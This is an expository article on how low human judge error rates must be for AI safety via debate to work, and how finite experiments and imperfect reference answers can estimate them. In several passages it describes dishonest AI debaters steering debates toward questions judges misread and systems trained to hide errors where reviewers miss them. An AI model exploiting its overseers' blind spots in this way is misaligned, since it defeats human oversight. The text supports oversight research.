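# Estimating very small human judge error rates from finite experimental samples

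## Debate, its human judges and the question of their error rate

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, and theorists have since proved conditions under which an honest debater can expect to win. Their proofs assume a judge who answers correctly or errs only rarely. Experiments can test whether people meet that assumption, but each experiment collects only a finite number of judgments.

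### From a long argument to one disputed step

AI training already relies on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training moves the model toward the outputs they rated highly. How well this works depends on the task. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can recognize good or bad performance in others that they cannot demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. Still other tasks produce outputs whose flaws are too subtle or too deeply buried for a person to find without help.

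Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use the example of a long legal contract to motivate their work in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Every passage of a contract matters, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If a model were trained in the ordinary way to write contracts, an expert would have to read each draft line by line to produce a single label, "sound" or "unsound". Doing that thousands of times would be too expensive.

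In a debate, the AI systems do most of the reading. Suppose that one of them, Alice, has drafted a 300-page supply contract and claims that the supplier can never raise the price without the buyer's consent. A second system, Bob, is rewarded for beating Alice. Bob says the claim is false because clause 41 lets the supplier pass on higher delivery costs. Alice replies that delivery costs are separate from the price. Bob answers that clause 2 defines the price to include delivery. The dispute now depends on whether that is what clause 2 says, which the judge can decide by reading a sentence or two, without looking at the rest of the contract. If the definition includes delivery, Bob should win.

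The judge can learn something about all 300 pages from such a short exchange because Bob was free to attack any of them. If Bob is a strong debater and Bob's best attack fails, that is evidence that no better attack exists. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can learn which of two professionals is probably stronger by seeing who wins a game, even if the amateur cannot evaluate the moves. The comparison holds only if, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

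Debaters can also narrow down a long chain of reasoning, even though it has no separate clauses to point at. Alice states the result she had reached at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half. An argument of 1,024 steps shrinks to a single step after ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The judge's task can take two forms. In the basic game of 2018, the judge reads the complete exchange and names a winner. In recursive debate, the judge rules only on the step left at the end, which is one small claim or inference within the larger argument, presented by itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes recursive debate as the typical arrangement.

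A judge can find a step in an argument easy to check even when the subject is difficult. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The last step might say that an object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the object is therefore unique. A person who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, however, and asked whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they do not understand, and whether a debater could slip a hidden flaw past them. They also suspected that a judge who sees only three of a hundred statements at a time might make more mistakes than one who follows the whole debate.

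An error rate measured on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the error rate on the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read short debates between two AI models, with three turns of about 100 words for each side, and then choose between two statements. In the basic version of the task, 57.6% chose correctly after reading the debate, up from 41.3% before. The same people could misread a single clause far less often than they misjudged whole debates.

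### The human oracle and the debate guarantee

To prove anything about debate, theorists need a mathematical stand-in for the judge. They use an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for a box that takes a question and returns an answer without revealing how it got there. In the simplest version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, the human oracle returns yes or no and always gives the same answer to the same question. In a second version the answer is random, and each answer is independent of the others. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes the random version as

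H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For the question about clause 2, the oracle might return "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Of 200 judges who behaved like this oracle, about 180 would say yes. The model has no place for a judge's tiredness, or for the possibility that one judge is better than the next. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observe that all theoretical work on debate so far has treated human judgment as a black box of this kind.

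A debate guarantee is a theorem about what happens when an honest debater meets an opponent who may use any strategy. Its first part, completeness, means that if the claim under debate is true, the debater who honestly defends it wins with high probability. Its second part, soundness, means that if the claim is false, the debater who honestly attacks it wins with high probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins every time in their protocols when the oracle always answers a given query the same way. When the oracle is random, they prove only that the verdict favors a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false claim with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate closes much of this gap, since the majority verdict of 101 independent debates, each right with probability 3/5, is right about 98% of the time.

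Later theorems are stronger in some respects. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does, and that this holds on each question, not just on average. Their result covers questions that break down into sub-claims in a stable way, so that the answer does not depend on a few small errors. Human effort can also stay low. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' simplest protocols, the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little of a debate's transcript a judge needs to inspect.

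All of this depends on the judge. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, the correct answer is whatever a long computation would produce if it could consult the human oracle at every step, and debate is an efficient way of reaching the same answer. If most people misread definitions like the one in clause 2, the misreading is part of the oracle, and a perfectly played debate will reproduce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and they list the effect of an oracle that answers some questions wrongly as an open problem.

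Buhl and colleagues make the condition an explicit assumption in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. They assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judges. Because human time is expensive, a model trained to imitate the judges would decide most debates, so people must judge answers accurately and the model must predict their judgments accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, but they worry about mistakes that people make consistently. They do not know what level of consistent error would be low enough.

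Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest that debate removes biases and adds reasoning power when the judge is good enough, but amplifies a poor judge's weaknesses because the debaters learn to exploit them. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of quality. Irving and Askell present this only as an intuition, and add that the threshold could vary widely between questions.

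### What a run of correct judgments shows

The judge error rate is the probability that a judgment differs from the reference answer, which is the answer the experimenters treat as correct. The rate describes a population, meaning all judgments of interest made by a stated group of judges on a stated range of questions. An experiment observes only a sample of these judgments. If 3 of 200 sampled judgments are errors, the sample error rate is 1.5%. The population error rate, which is the one that matters for a debate guarantee, might be higher or lower.

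An experiment that finds no errors in 100 judgments cannot reliably distinguish a judge error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the judgments are independent and the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n judgments is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so judges who are wrong once in every hundred judgments would show no errors in more than a third of such experiments. Judges who are wrong once in a thousand would show none about 90% of the time.

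The difference matters because of the number of judgments involved. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, such as answering questions and judging debates. An error rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong answers in every million, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%.

The error rate also has to be measured on the right population of questions, which is hard in debate. The question distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different questions reach the judges, depends on what the debaters choose to argue about. Suppose that judges would misread only 50 clauses in a library of 10,000. On clauses drawn at random, their error rate is 0.5%. If dishonest debaters learn to steer half of all debates toward those 50 clauses, the error rate in actual debates is about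 50%, although the judges have not changed. Irving (2025) distinguishes the natural distribution from the one that trained debaters induce, and warns that a low error rate on the first does not ensure safety. He adds that researchers can at least observe the second from the debaters' behavior. There is reason to expect some steering. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge, and they think such training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless further measures restrict them.

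### Calls for experiments with people

In 2019, Irving and Askell made the first extended case for measuring human judges. AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate, so the two researchers proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge, which turns the study of debate into ordinary social science. They asked how skilled people are as judges by default, whether good judges can be told apart from bad ones, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether training or teamwork helps. Such an experiment needs questions whose true answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. It also needs debaters who are good at lying, because an honest debater's win over a clumsy liar shows very little about the judge.

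Irving and Askell had tried a few such debates informally. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson who watched the whole debate mistook the liar for the honest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Their main worry about a full research program was that experiments would suggest a method works when it does not.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly calls for work on systematic human error and for tests of debate protocols with human participants. It suggests starting with small trials to improve the design of later studies. One proposed experiment would use people to test prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other assigns each a probability. Another would examine whether small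 changes in the inputs alter the outcome. The agenda also notes that it is hard for people checking AI work for rare failures to stay attentive when nearly all of it is fine.

These calls concern how good judges are and how to make them better. Irving (2025) comes closest to requesting a numerical error rate. He proposes assuming that the human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from a stated distribution, and he wants such assumptions to be "verifiable via experiment". In the comments under the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how that could be done, since many questions for the oracle have no known answer to compare with. Irving offered two options. The first is to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time, which can sometimes be more accurate. This gives some information about ε if the question distribution is also known.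 The second is for developers to raise the ε that a protocol tolerates until the protocol stops being useful, and then lower it slightly. Irving called this option not amazing, and it determines how much error the protocol can withstand without measuring how much error the judges make.

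## How small the error rate must be

The error threshold ε, the largest judge error rate that a debate guarantee tolerates, depends on how the debate uses the judgments. Suppose that judges' mistakes may spoil at most 5% of verdicts. An argument that fails if any one of 100 judgments is wrong then needs judges who err about once in 2,000 judgments, while an argument that rests on a broad majority of the evidence can tolerate an error rate of one in 100. Theorists have stated the requirement in several ways that lead to very different figures, so this section applies the same 5% limit to each to make them comparable.

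### When every judgment has to be right

The simplest case is an argument of T steps in which a judge rules on every step and the verdict is right only if all T rulings are right. If the judge errs on each step with probability at most ε, the probability of at least one error is at most Tε. This is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep that sum within an allowance α, the judge error rate must satisfy

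ε ≤ α / T.

With 100 steps and an allowance of 5%, the threshold is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The union bound holds no matter how the errors depend on one another. If they are independent, the exact probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. Setting this to 5% with T = 100 gives ε = 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or 0.0513%, so assuming independence relaxes the requirement very little. Judges with an error rate of 1% would make at least one mistake in 63% of such arguments.

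| Judgments that must all be right | ε from the union bound | ε if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.256% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.0513% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.00513% |

For a given error rate per judgment, fewer verdicts fail when the errors are clustered. If judges who misunderstand a subject get all 100 steps wrong and everyone else gets all 100 right, a 5% error rate per judgment makes only 5% of verdicts fail. That rate is a hundred times the union bound's threshold of 0.05%. But an experimenter who does not know how the errors cluster can rely only on the 0.05% threshold.

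Many arguments are less fragile than this. Li and colleagues compare two ways of combining sub-claims. A single mistake overturns a claim that requires all its sub-claims to hold. But if a claim requires only a majority, and two-thirds of its sub-claims hold, mistakes must reach a sixth of all the sub-claims before the result changes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference as a number, ρ. A way of combining sub-claims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε when each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The threshold is then α/ρ.

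For a claim that needs all of its 99 sub-claims, ρ is 99 and the threshold is again about 0.05%. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4, however many sub-claims there are. Overturning the majority takes errors on a quarter of the true sub-claims (1/6 divided by 2/3), and if the answer to each is wrong with probability ε, this happens with probability at most 4ε. Judges could then err on up to 1.25% of sub-claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced stability to deal with errors in the debaters' own estimates, but the same inequality applies to judges' errors.

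Recursive debates split claims repeatedly, so the factor ρ compounds. If judges err with probability ε at the bottom level, claims one level up are wrong with probability at most ρε, and claims two levels up with probability at most ρ²ε. With d levels, ε must be at most α/ρᵈ to keep the top-level error rate within α. For α = 5%, three levels of two-thirds majorities give a threshold of 5%/64, or 0.078%. If every claim instead needs all of its 99 sub-claims, three levels contain 970,299 bottom-level judgments, and the threshold falls to about one error in 19 million.

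### A series of checks by one person

Most theory of debate treats human answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead includes human mistakes in its formulas. In its setting, a single AI system defends a claim, with no opponent, and a person checks parts of it. The running example is an organizer reviewing a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. For each check, the organizer draws one requirement at random, for instance that a certain speaker's two sessions do not overlap, and compares the entries with the records. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

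Two bounds describe each round. The number q is the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. If a schedule has J requirements and violates at least one, a random draw finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, so q = 1 − 1/J. The number c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly, so 1 − c is the largest possible judge error rate in that round. In the worst case, every bungled check passes a false claim. A false claim then passes with probability at most

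q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and the organizer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated probability of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues' first theorem guarantees that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the AI system says and however it adapts to earlier questions. This holds because each check multiplies a false claim's score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score does not grow on average. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, for example at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

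By their second theorem, the organizer accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ if K rounds are enough to reach the required score and the bounds are the same in every round. Here a is the lowest probability that an honest AI system gives an answer good enough to pass a correct check.

Suppose δ is 5% and each correct check exposes a false claim with probability 14%, so q = 0.86. With a careful checker, the score first exceeds 20 after 20 passed checks. If the AI system always answers adequately, only human errors count, and accepting true claims with 95% probability requires c²⁰ ≥ 0.95. This gives c ≥ 0.9974, or a judge error rate of at most about 0.26% per round. If the AI system gives an inadequate answer once in a thousand rounds, the judge's error rate can be at most 0.16%.

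Human error raises the risk of rejecting a true claim much more than the risk of accepting a false one. Freivalds' check, for example, is a quick randomized test that catches a wrong matrix product at least half the time. A perfect checker needs five passes to bring the risk of accepting a wrong product below 5%, since 0.5⁵ is 3.1%. A person who makes a mistake on 10% of checks needs only one more pass, since 0.55⁶ is 2.8%. But that person would get through all six checks without a mistake only 53% of the time, and any mistake could cause a correct product to be rejected. The strict figure of 0.26% therefore comes mainly from the rule that one failed check ends the review.

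Adding checks to a review makes it less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the person gets the first check wrong 1.5% of the time, and the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. They find that any review of 2 to 11 checks keeps false acceptances within 10% and false rejections within 20%. In another example, they assume that a person who multiplies two matrices directly makes a mistake 6.2% of the time, which is too often to meet a 5% target. Five Freivalds checks, each with an assumed error rate of just under 0.9%, meet the target.

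Zhang and colleagues chose those error rates to illustrate the formulas. They ran simulations only with AI models and leave each application to supply its own bounds. Their theorems allow dependent rounds but require c to hold at every point in the dialogue, whatever the AI system has just said. An average error rate from an experiment does not establish this, because a person who gets 0.1% of checks wrong on average might get 20% wrong when they follow a deliberately confusing answer.

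### Tolerating a fraction of wrong answers

A guarantee can also accept that some human answers are wrong and limit the harm they do. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving does this without assuming that anyone knows which answers are wrong. For the human oracle H and a question distribution μ, his limit on human error is

Pr(H is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

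Irving then lets one debater overwrite a fraction ε of the answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the human oracle answers a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's claim is false and her argument works only because people answer certain questions wrongly, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers, since by assumption they fit within his allowance. But he can also mark questions that people answer correctly and falsify the answers. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives an ε-fraction of errors.

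Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions about contract clauses and ε is 0.5%, so Bob may overwrite 50 answers. If Alice's claim follows from any one of 60 separate clauses, at least ten of her arguments survive and she wins. If her only argument depends on her reading of three particular clauses, Bob can overwrite the answer about one of them and she loses, even if she is right. Raising ε protects against more human error but also causes more true claims to be rejected.

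The effect of ε also depends on how many irrelevant questions μ contains. Wei Dai, who had asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, illustrated this in the comments with an oracle that reports whether any computer program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to the one under debate, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer. Alice would then seem to have little chance unless she could prove her case without the oracle. The same would happen in the contract example if only 50 of the 10,000 questions concerned the contract in dispute.

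Bob cannot write out a rule covering every possible question. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and ask Cliff about each question afresh. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff marks too many. However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this. If the debaters have limited computing power, the method also protects only against sets of errors that an efficient rule can pick out.

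Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat tolerance for errors as a property of the task. Their alternative to debate uses a single AI prover, to avoid relying on two equally capable AI systems of which one is truthful. The prover must convince a verifier that it correctly carried out a long computation that consults the human oracle many times. Chen and colleagues call the computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A 1%-robust computation with 10,000 human answers gives the same output if any 100 of them are wrong.

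They consider this robustness a natural requirement because human judgment is error-prone, and an output that changes with a few human answers means little. They also need it for efficiency, because if the output depended on every answer, the verifier would have to check them all. With a robust computation, the verifier can make the prover commit to a complete list of questions and answers, then ask the human oracle a random sample of the questions. If the prover falsified more than a fraction ε of the answers, k random checks miss all the false ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. Catching such a prover with 95% probability takes 29 checks when ε is 10%, 299 when it is 1% and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. The number of human judgments therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε. The version that must withstand provers with unlimited computing power needs more judgments, and their number also grows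 with the number of levels at which later questions depend on earlier answers.

In this approach, ε is a property of the computation, and it limits the judges' errors and the prover's undetected lies combined, since both count as wrong answers. Suppose a computation is 1%-robust and its questions do not depend on earlier answers. If judges err on 0.4% of questions, only 0.6% is left for the prover's lies, and the number of spot checks needed rises from 299 to 498.

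The allowance also applies to each computation separately, whereas a judge error rate is an average over many. If we ignore the prover and judges err independently on 0.8% of questions, a computation with 10,000 answers contains about 80 errors on average and exceeds its limit of 100 only about 1% of the time. If errors cluster in certain computations, most computations could exceed the limit at the same average error rate. To guarantee that at least 95% of computations stay within the limit however the errors cluster, the average error rate must be at most 5% of 1%, or 0.05%.

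### One judgment on a step that a debater selects

In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023), the judge sees very few of an argument's steps. In the version with a consistent oracle, Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to one step he says is mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. Even an argument with a million steps gets only one check, so errors do not accumulate over the steps. If judges erred independently and with the same probability on every step, an error rate of 5% would be low enough.

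But Bob chooses which step to challenge. Suppose that Alice's argument is sound and has 10,000 steps, and that most judges would misjudge the same five, or 0.05%. If Bob knows which five, he can get a wrong ruling in nearly every debate. Alice can exploit the same weakness by building a false argument whose only flawed steps are ones that judges accept even when an honest Bob points them out.

For errors that most judges share, the threshold therefore depends on whether an argument contains any step that most judges get wrong. If these steps make up a fraction ε of all steps, then by the union bound again, up to a fraction Tε of arguments with T steps contain at least one. For arguments of 10,000 steps, ε would have to be 0.0005% to keep that bound at 5%, even though the judge rules only once per debate.

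Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze an oracle that gives random answers. In this case, Alice states how likely people are to answer yes at each step, and if Bob disputes a figure, the verifier estimates it by asking people the same question many times. In a computation of T steps, a shift of about 1/T in the oracle's probabilities at every step can change the final result substantially. They therefore assume a limit K on how sensitive the whole computation is to such shifts. If no answer probability shifts by more than Δ, the probability of a yes at the end shifts by less than KΔ. Allowing a final shift of 5% gives Δ = 0.05/K, which is 2.5% when K is 2 and 0.05% when K is 100. Δ is the largest shift allowed on any question, so a low average error rate is not enough if people consistently misjudge even one question.

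The number of human answers this protocol needs stays constant as arguments grow longer, but it is very large. With K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million answers to the disputed question, enough to estimate a probability to within 1/600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make a proof work, and a practical protocol would need better ones.

*Debate is efficient with your time* counts how many bits of a debate the judge must read. For a computation with about a million elementary operations, the judge needs to read only 20 bits to find the operation that Bob disputes and three to check its output against its two inputs. If all 23 readings had to be right, the union bound would allow an error rate of 0.22% per reading. The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, and reading one bit is far easier than interpreting a contract. How human judgments would change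 the count is an open problem.

Repeating a debate to catch more lies can make the requirement stricter. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob selects sub-claims at random with suitable probabilities, and the judge rules on the one left at the end. If Alice is lying, each run exposes her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, this bound is 1/64, so 191 runs are enough to catch her with 95% probability. If Alice loses the whole debate as soon as she loses one run, an honest Alice needs 191 correct rulings, and the threshold from the union bound is 0.026%. Li and colleagues assume that the oracle is correct, so their theorem does not cover a judge who makes errors.

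Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case of an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. The problem has two versions, one with errors on an arbitrary subset of limited size and one with arbitrary errors on a subset chosen at random. The arbitrary subset is more dangerous because it may consist of exactly the questions that matter most to the argument. Irving's rule, which lets Bob overwrite a fraction of the answers, partly solves that case, but his result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

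Because debaters select the questions, an error threshold means little unless the question distribution is specified. Irving's natural distribution consists of the questions people normally receive. If debaters can make any question at most k times as common as it is in that distribution, a natural error rate of ε can rise to at most kε in debates. In the earlier example of a library of 10,000 clauses, steering half of all debates toward 50 clauses makes those clauses 100 times as common, so keeping the error rate in debates below 5% would require a natural rate below 0.05%. Nobody has established a limit on k for real debaters. The claim that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions also remains an assumption for both distributions.

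### Judge errors and system errors

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues also contains an ε, but it refers to the errors of the AI system. They write ε′ for the largest fraction of cases in which the system makes mistakes after successful debate training, and ε for a somewhat larger limit that must hold while the system is in use. The acceptable level depends on how much damage errors could do. If sabotaging a research project takes at least Z bad actions, the system must be unlikely to take that many before its environment is reset. Suppose Z is 10 and the system takes 2,000 actions between resets. An error rate of 0.1% would then mean two bad actions on average, which leaves a margin, but a rate of 1% would mean 20, which is more than Z. To be cautious, they assume that every error does as much harm as possible.

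Judge errors enter their argument earlier, together with the errors of the model trained to imitate the judges. These errors can add up, so if a debate protocol tolerates wrong rulings on 0.05% of questions and the model differs from the judges on 0.02%, the judges can be wrong on no more than 0.03%.

No fixed formula converts a judge error rate into a system error rate. Judges who err at random on 1% of questions might still train a system that is almost always right, if their mistakes cancel out, but judges who consistently approve one rare kind of false result could train a system to produce it constantly. The main theorem on prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, shows that the debater answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. An ε of 1% therefore means that the AI system is correct more than 95% of the time, but it does not indicate how often judges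 err.

None of these works states how low the judge error rate must be for a real debate system. Irving and Chen and colleagues leave ε as a free parameter. Buhl and colleagues give no figure for acceptable human error, or for ε′, ε or Z. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues prove their theorems for an oracle whose answers count as correct. Zhang and colleagues give figures for human error, but only as assumptions in worked examples. An experimenter who wants a target has to calculate it by choosing an allowance and deciding which judgments the verdict depends on. For a 5% allowance and 100 judgments that must all be right, the target is 0.05% per judgment.

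## What counts as a judge error

To test whether judges meet a target error rate such as 0.05%, an experimenter needs reference answers to score each judgment as right or wrong. Much of debate theory doesn't use them. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model of doubly-efficient debate defines correctness by human judgment, so the human oracle's error rate is zero.

They made this choice because the classical theorems about checking a powerful prover's work cover only tasks with mathematically precise definitions. The meaning of a contract has no such definition, so human judgment takes its place. Chen and colleagues also let human judgment dictate correctness, yet their robustness condition allows for some wrong answers, which requires a standard of correctness separate from the answer itself. Their suggestion of asking several people and taking the majority answer hints at one such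 standard, under which the correct answer is the one most people would give, so a single judge can be wrong but the majority can't.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that every statement is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of it, although neither the person nor the AI system can look up which it is. Their model therefore doesn't cover statements without a definite truth value.

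Irving and Askell describe a position in between, where the correct answer is the one a person would give after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Under this definition judges can be wrong by their own standards, but nobody can observe the correct answer, and Irving and Askell are unsure whether the concept is well defined for real people. They also expect some disagreements to persist even in reflective equilibrium. Those questions have no single correct answer, so a judge error rate has no clear meaning for them.

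### Wei Dai's objection and Irving's reply

Wei Dai's objection to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* begins with how researchers would check Irving's limit ε. They would have to draw questions from the stated distribution, collect people's answers and count the wrong ones. They can call an answer wrong only if they know the right one from another source, and no such source exists for many of the questions developers would want to ask people. Researchers cannot count errors on those questions, so ε remains an assumption.

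Irving and Askell met the same difficulty in 2019 and saw that it comes with any need for debate, because developers who had a source of true answers could train an AI system on it directly. Their proposed experiments use questions with known answers, so judge errors can be counted, but the measured rate may not hold for the questions where debate is needed.

The objection is weaker for single steps than for whole questions. Anyone can check whether a report on a new AI system gives the figure that a debater quotes, even if nobody knows whether the system is safe. Some steps will still require judgment, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect experts to disagree on such questions even after a debate or a similar method has broken the problem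 down.

Irving's first reply disputes the premise that no better source exists, since a team with more expertise and time can sometimes supply the reference answers. Suppose judges spend two minutes on each of 2,000 questions about contract clauses, and a team of lawyers spends an hour on each. The two groups disagree on 30 questions. If the lawyers are always right, the judges' error rate in this sample is 1.5%. But suppose both groups rely on the same outdated rule about what "delivery" covers, and it leads them to the same wrong answer on another 40 questions. The judges were then wrong on 70 questions, or 3.5%, and the comparison misses the other 40 errors.

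Whether extra effort helps depends on why people make the mistake. Another commenter on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley, lists illness, tiredness, hurry, stress, manipulation, the person's skill and the difficulty of the task among the causes. A rested team with an hour per question will avoid most mistakes caused by hurry, but not a mistake that its whole profession makes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, which physicists widely accepted in the nineteenth century. A judge in 1880 who said that light needs a medium would have agreed with a panel of leading physicists, and both would have been wrong. Physicists changed their minds because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and might never have done so if they had only spent more time on the old evidence.

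Shared mistakes may also be more common in debates than in an experimenter's sample. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI systems for human approval concentrates their errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Debaters trained against human judges face a similar incentive.

Irving's reply is therefore more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. When a better-resourced team overturns a judgment, the judgment was probably wrong, and enough such reversals show that ε is too high. A low rate of disagreement shows that ε is low only if the team rarely shares the judges' mistakes.

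### The arithmetic of an imperfect reference

Suppose that a judge answers a yes/no question wrongly with probability ε, and that the reference answer is wrong with probability η, independently of the judge. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the probability of disagreement is

d = ε(1 − η) + η(1 − ε) = ε + η − 2εη.

Suppose the judge error rate ε is 0.1% and the reference error rate η is 1%. In 100,000 judgments, the judge makes about 100 errors and the reference about 1,000. In one case both are wrong, so they agree and the errors go undetected. That leaves 99 + 999 = 1,098 disagreements, or about 1.1% of judgments. An experimenter who trusted the reference would overstate the judge error rate elevenfold, and 91% of the apparent judge errors would be mistakes in the reference.

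If η is known, solving the equation for ε removes the distortion:

ε = (d − η) / (1 − 2η).

With d = 1.098% and η = 1%, this gives 0.098%/0.98, or 0.1%, as it should. The formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrects a measured rate for the errors of the test that measured it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general form:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

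Here θ is the true rate, p is the share of cases the test flags, q₁ is the probability that it flags a case it should flag, and q₀ is the probability that it clears a case it should clear. In a debate experiment, the test is the comparison with the reference, and q₀ and q₁ both equal 1 − η.

The correction works only if η is known very precisely. The table shows what an experimenter would conclude from the same 1.098% disagreement under slightly different beliefs about the reference.

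| Assumed reference error rate η | Corrected judge error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.30% |
| 0.9% | 0.20% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.002% |
| 1.2% | −0.10% |

A mistake of a tenth of a percentage point in η either doubles the estimate or pushes it below zero. Negative rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalog. For the film catalog MovieLens, it had only three labeled out-of-catalog items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

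*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that uncertainty about the human labelers' own error rates adds variance to a corrected estimate, and that labeling more items does not reduce this added variance. To reduce it, researchers must measure η on questions whose answers are certain. If they find 10 reference errors in 1,000 such questions, the standard error of η is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the ε they are trying to estimate. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 990,000 questions with certain answers, and researchers who had those could test the judges on them directly.

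An experimenter can instead skip the correction and count every disagreement as a judge error. This is cautious when the errors are independent and both rates are below 50%, because d is then at least ε. But d is then also at least η, so if the reference is wrong on 1% of questions, even perfect judges would appear to err 1% of the time and could not meet a threshold of 0.05%.

### When judge and reference share mistakes

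If the errors are not independent, the calculation needs one more quantity, the probability c that judge and reference are both wrong on the same question. The disagreement rate becomes

d = ε + η − 2c.

Suppose ε and η are both 1% and the judge repeats 90% of the reference's mistakes, so c is 0.9%. The disagreement rate d is then 0.2%, a fifth of the true judge error rate ε. In general, d understates ε when the judge repeats more than half of the reference's mistakes.

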